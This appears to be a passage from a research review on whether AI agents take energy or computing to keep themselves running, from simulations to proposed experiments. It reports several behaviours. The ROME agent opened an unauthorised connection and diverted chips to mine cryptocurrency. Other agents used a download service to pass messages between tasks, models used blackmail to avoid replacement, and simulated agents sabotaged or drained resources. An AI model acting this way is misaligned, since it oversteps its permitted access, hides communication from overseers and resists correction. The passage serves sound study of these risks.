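A model with four billion parameters uses 60 units of energy to generate 2,000 tokens, and one with nine billion uses 90. Agents gain 200 to 800 units by answering exam questions correctly, and they switch off when they reach zero unless another agent donates energy.

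The goal in the prompt largely determined whether agents helped each other. In the main experiment, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated, and the two largest models ran out of energy in every run. When the goal was to maximise the group's energy, one small model used 29% of its actions to donate and sometimes ran out itself. In another version, agents could sabotage a question so that nobody could earn from it, but only one model did so, four times in all.

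Discussion used energy here too. Without a discussion phase, agents competing for their own energy chose the same question 21 times per run instead of 13, but they generally stayed active longer because they saved that energy.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access and a real budget for their computing. The agents ran for about 12 weeks without assigned tasks. The researchers removed a clause in the software's standard prompt that told agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world".

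None of the agents earned enough to pay for itself, so the researchers had to introduce a $15 daily allowance. One agent sold a book of its essays for $5, the first income any of them earned by itself. The agents designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if its host machine failed. Masumori and colleagues report no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, though people monitored the agents and could stop them at any time.

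A robot's battery physically limits the energy it can use. *Butter-Bench* (2025) tests language models that control a robot on household errands. The best model completed 40% of tasks, compared with 95% for people. The robot had enough charge at the start of every scored task, so these results don't show how a model behaves when the robot's battery is running low.

### Computing taken without permission

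The most relevant incident outside a simulation involves ROME, an agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team trained it on tasks it attempted in isolated computing environments. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), ROME opened an unauthorised outside connection and diverted AI chips to mine cryptocurrency, which wasn't part of its task.

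ROME's mining comes closer to stealing energy than anything the agents did in the simulations, because mining turns computing time and electricity into money. But it doesn't show that ROME wanted to keep itself running. Training by trial and error can produce actions that nobody intended, and there is plenty of text online about mining on other people's machines. ROME may have copied a familiar pattern without any plan for the money. A survival motive would be much more plausible if there were evidence that ROME had tried to spend the money on its own computing.

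*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* also describes OpenAI agents that used a software download service to pass messages between separate tasks. They took a communication channel rather than computing power, and it is unclear whether the agents or the set-up was at fault.

An agent's motive for seeking resources affects how an operator can respond. If an agent takes extra chips to finish a job, a larger allowance or a way to ask for more may solve the problem. An agent that seeks resources to stay running may never have enough, because more energy always lets it run for longer. It would also have a reason to resist shutdown. Masumori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced, but those tests did not concern energy.

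Most of the simulations can't distinguish between these motives because their prompts make staying supplied part of the task. An agent that drains a reserve after being told to maintain its supply is following its instructions badly. The grid world comes closer to testing for an unprompted survival motive, but its prompt still mentions death and killing.

### Role-play and prompts

Masumori and Ikegami think models learn survival behaviour from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. If so, models could produce these results without any lasting wish to survive. A model given a story about two starving strangers, one of whom can kill the other, may simply continue it in a familiar way. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" version as a sign that its attacks reflected real survival instincts, but it could equally mean that the model was playing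 a different role.

Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere too. When Rehm kept an expulsion law the same but changed one sentence of the surrounding prompt, agents' willingness to vote for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%. In another test, the same kind of law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later. Results this sensitive to wording can show what a model does under a particular prompt, but they're a poor guide to how it would behave in a data centre.

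Taking energy in a simulation requires only a single command, whereas a real agent would need access to equipment and a way to avoid detection. The agents in these simulations took energy from each other, not from people, so the results don't show whether they would treat a household's electricity differently. The models in the grid-world simulations date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more or less likely to take energy.

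### A better experiment

A more informative test would give an agent an ordinary job, such as analysing a large dataset, on real computers isolated from the internet. The agent would have a fixed computing budget, but it could ask for more or reach idle chips that clearly belonged to someone else. Researchers would vary whether extra computing helped with the job and whether the agent would shut down when its budget ran out.

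| | Agent keeps running when the budget ends | Agent shuts down when the budget ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra computing helps the job** | Taking chips suggests a task motive | Either motive could explain taking chips |
| **Extra computing doesn't help the job** | Taking chips suggests a copied habit or an error | Taking chips suggests a survival motive |

In the bottom right-hand case, the agent would have to finish its job well before the budget ended. Otherwise it might take chips to complete the work.

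Researchers should repeat each case with several neutral prompts that don't mention death, and vary how scarce computing is and who owns the idle chips. They could also vary who has authority over the supply, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) does by giving some agents the role of boss or king. They should measure how much computing the agent takes and whether it asks first, hides what it did, and gives the chips back when told to.

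Such a test would need far more than six runs. If an agent takes no chips in n runs, its true rate of taking them is probably below about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence, when n is large). To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 such runs in each of the four cases, or 1,200 for each model and prompt.
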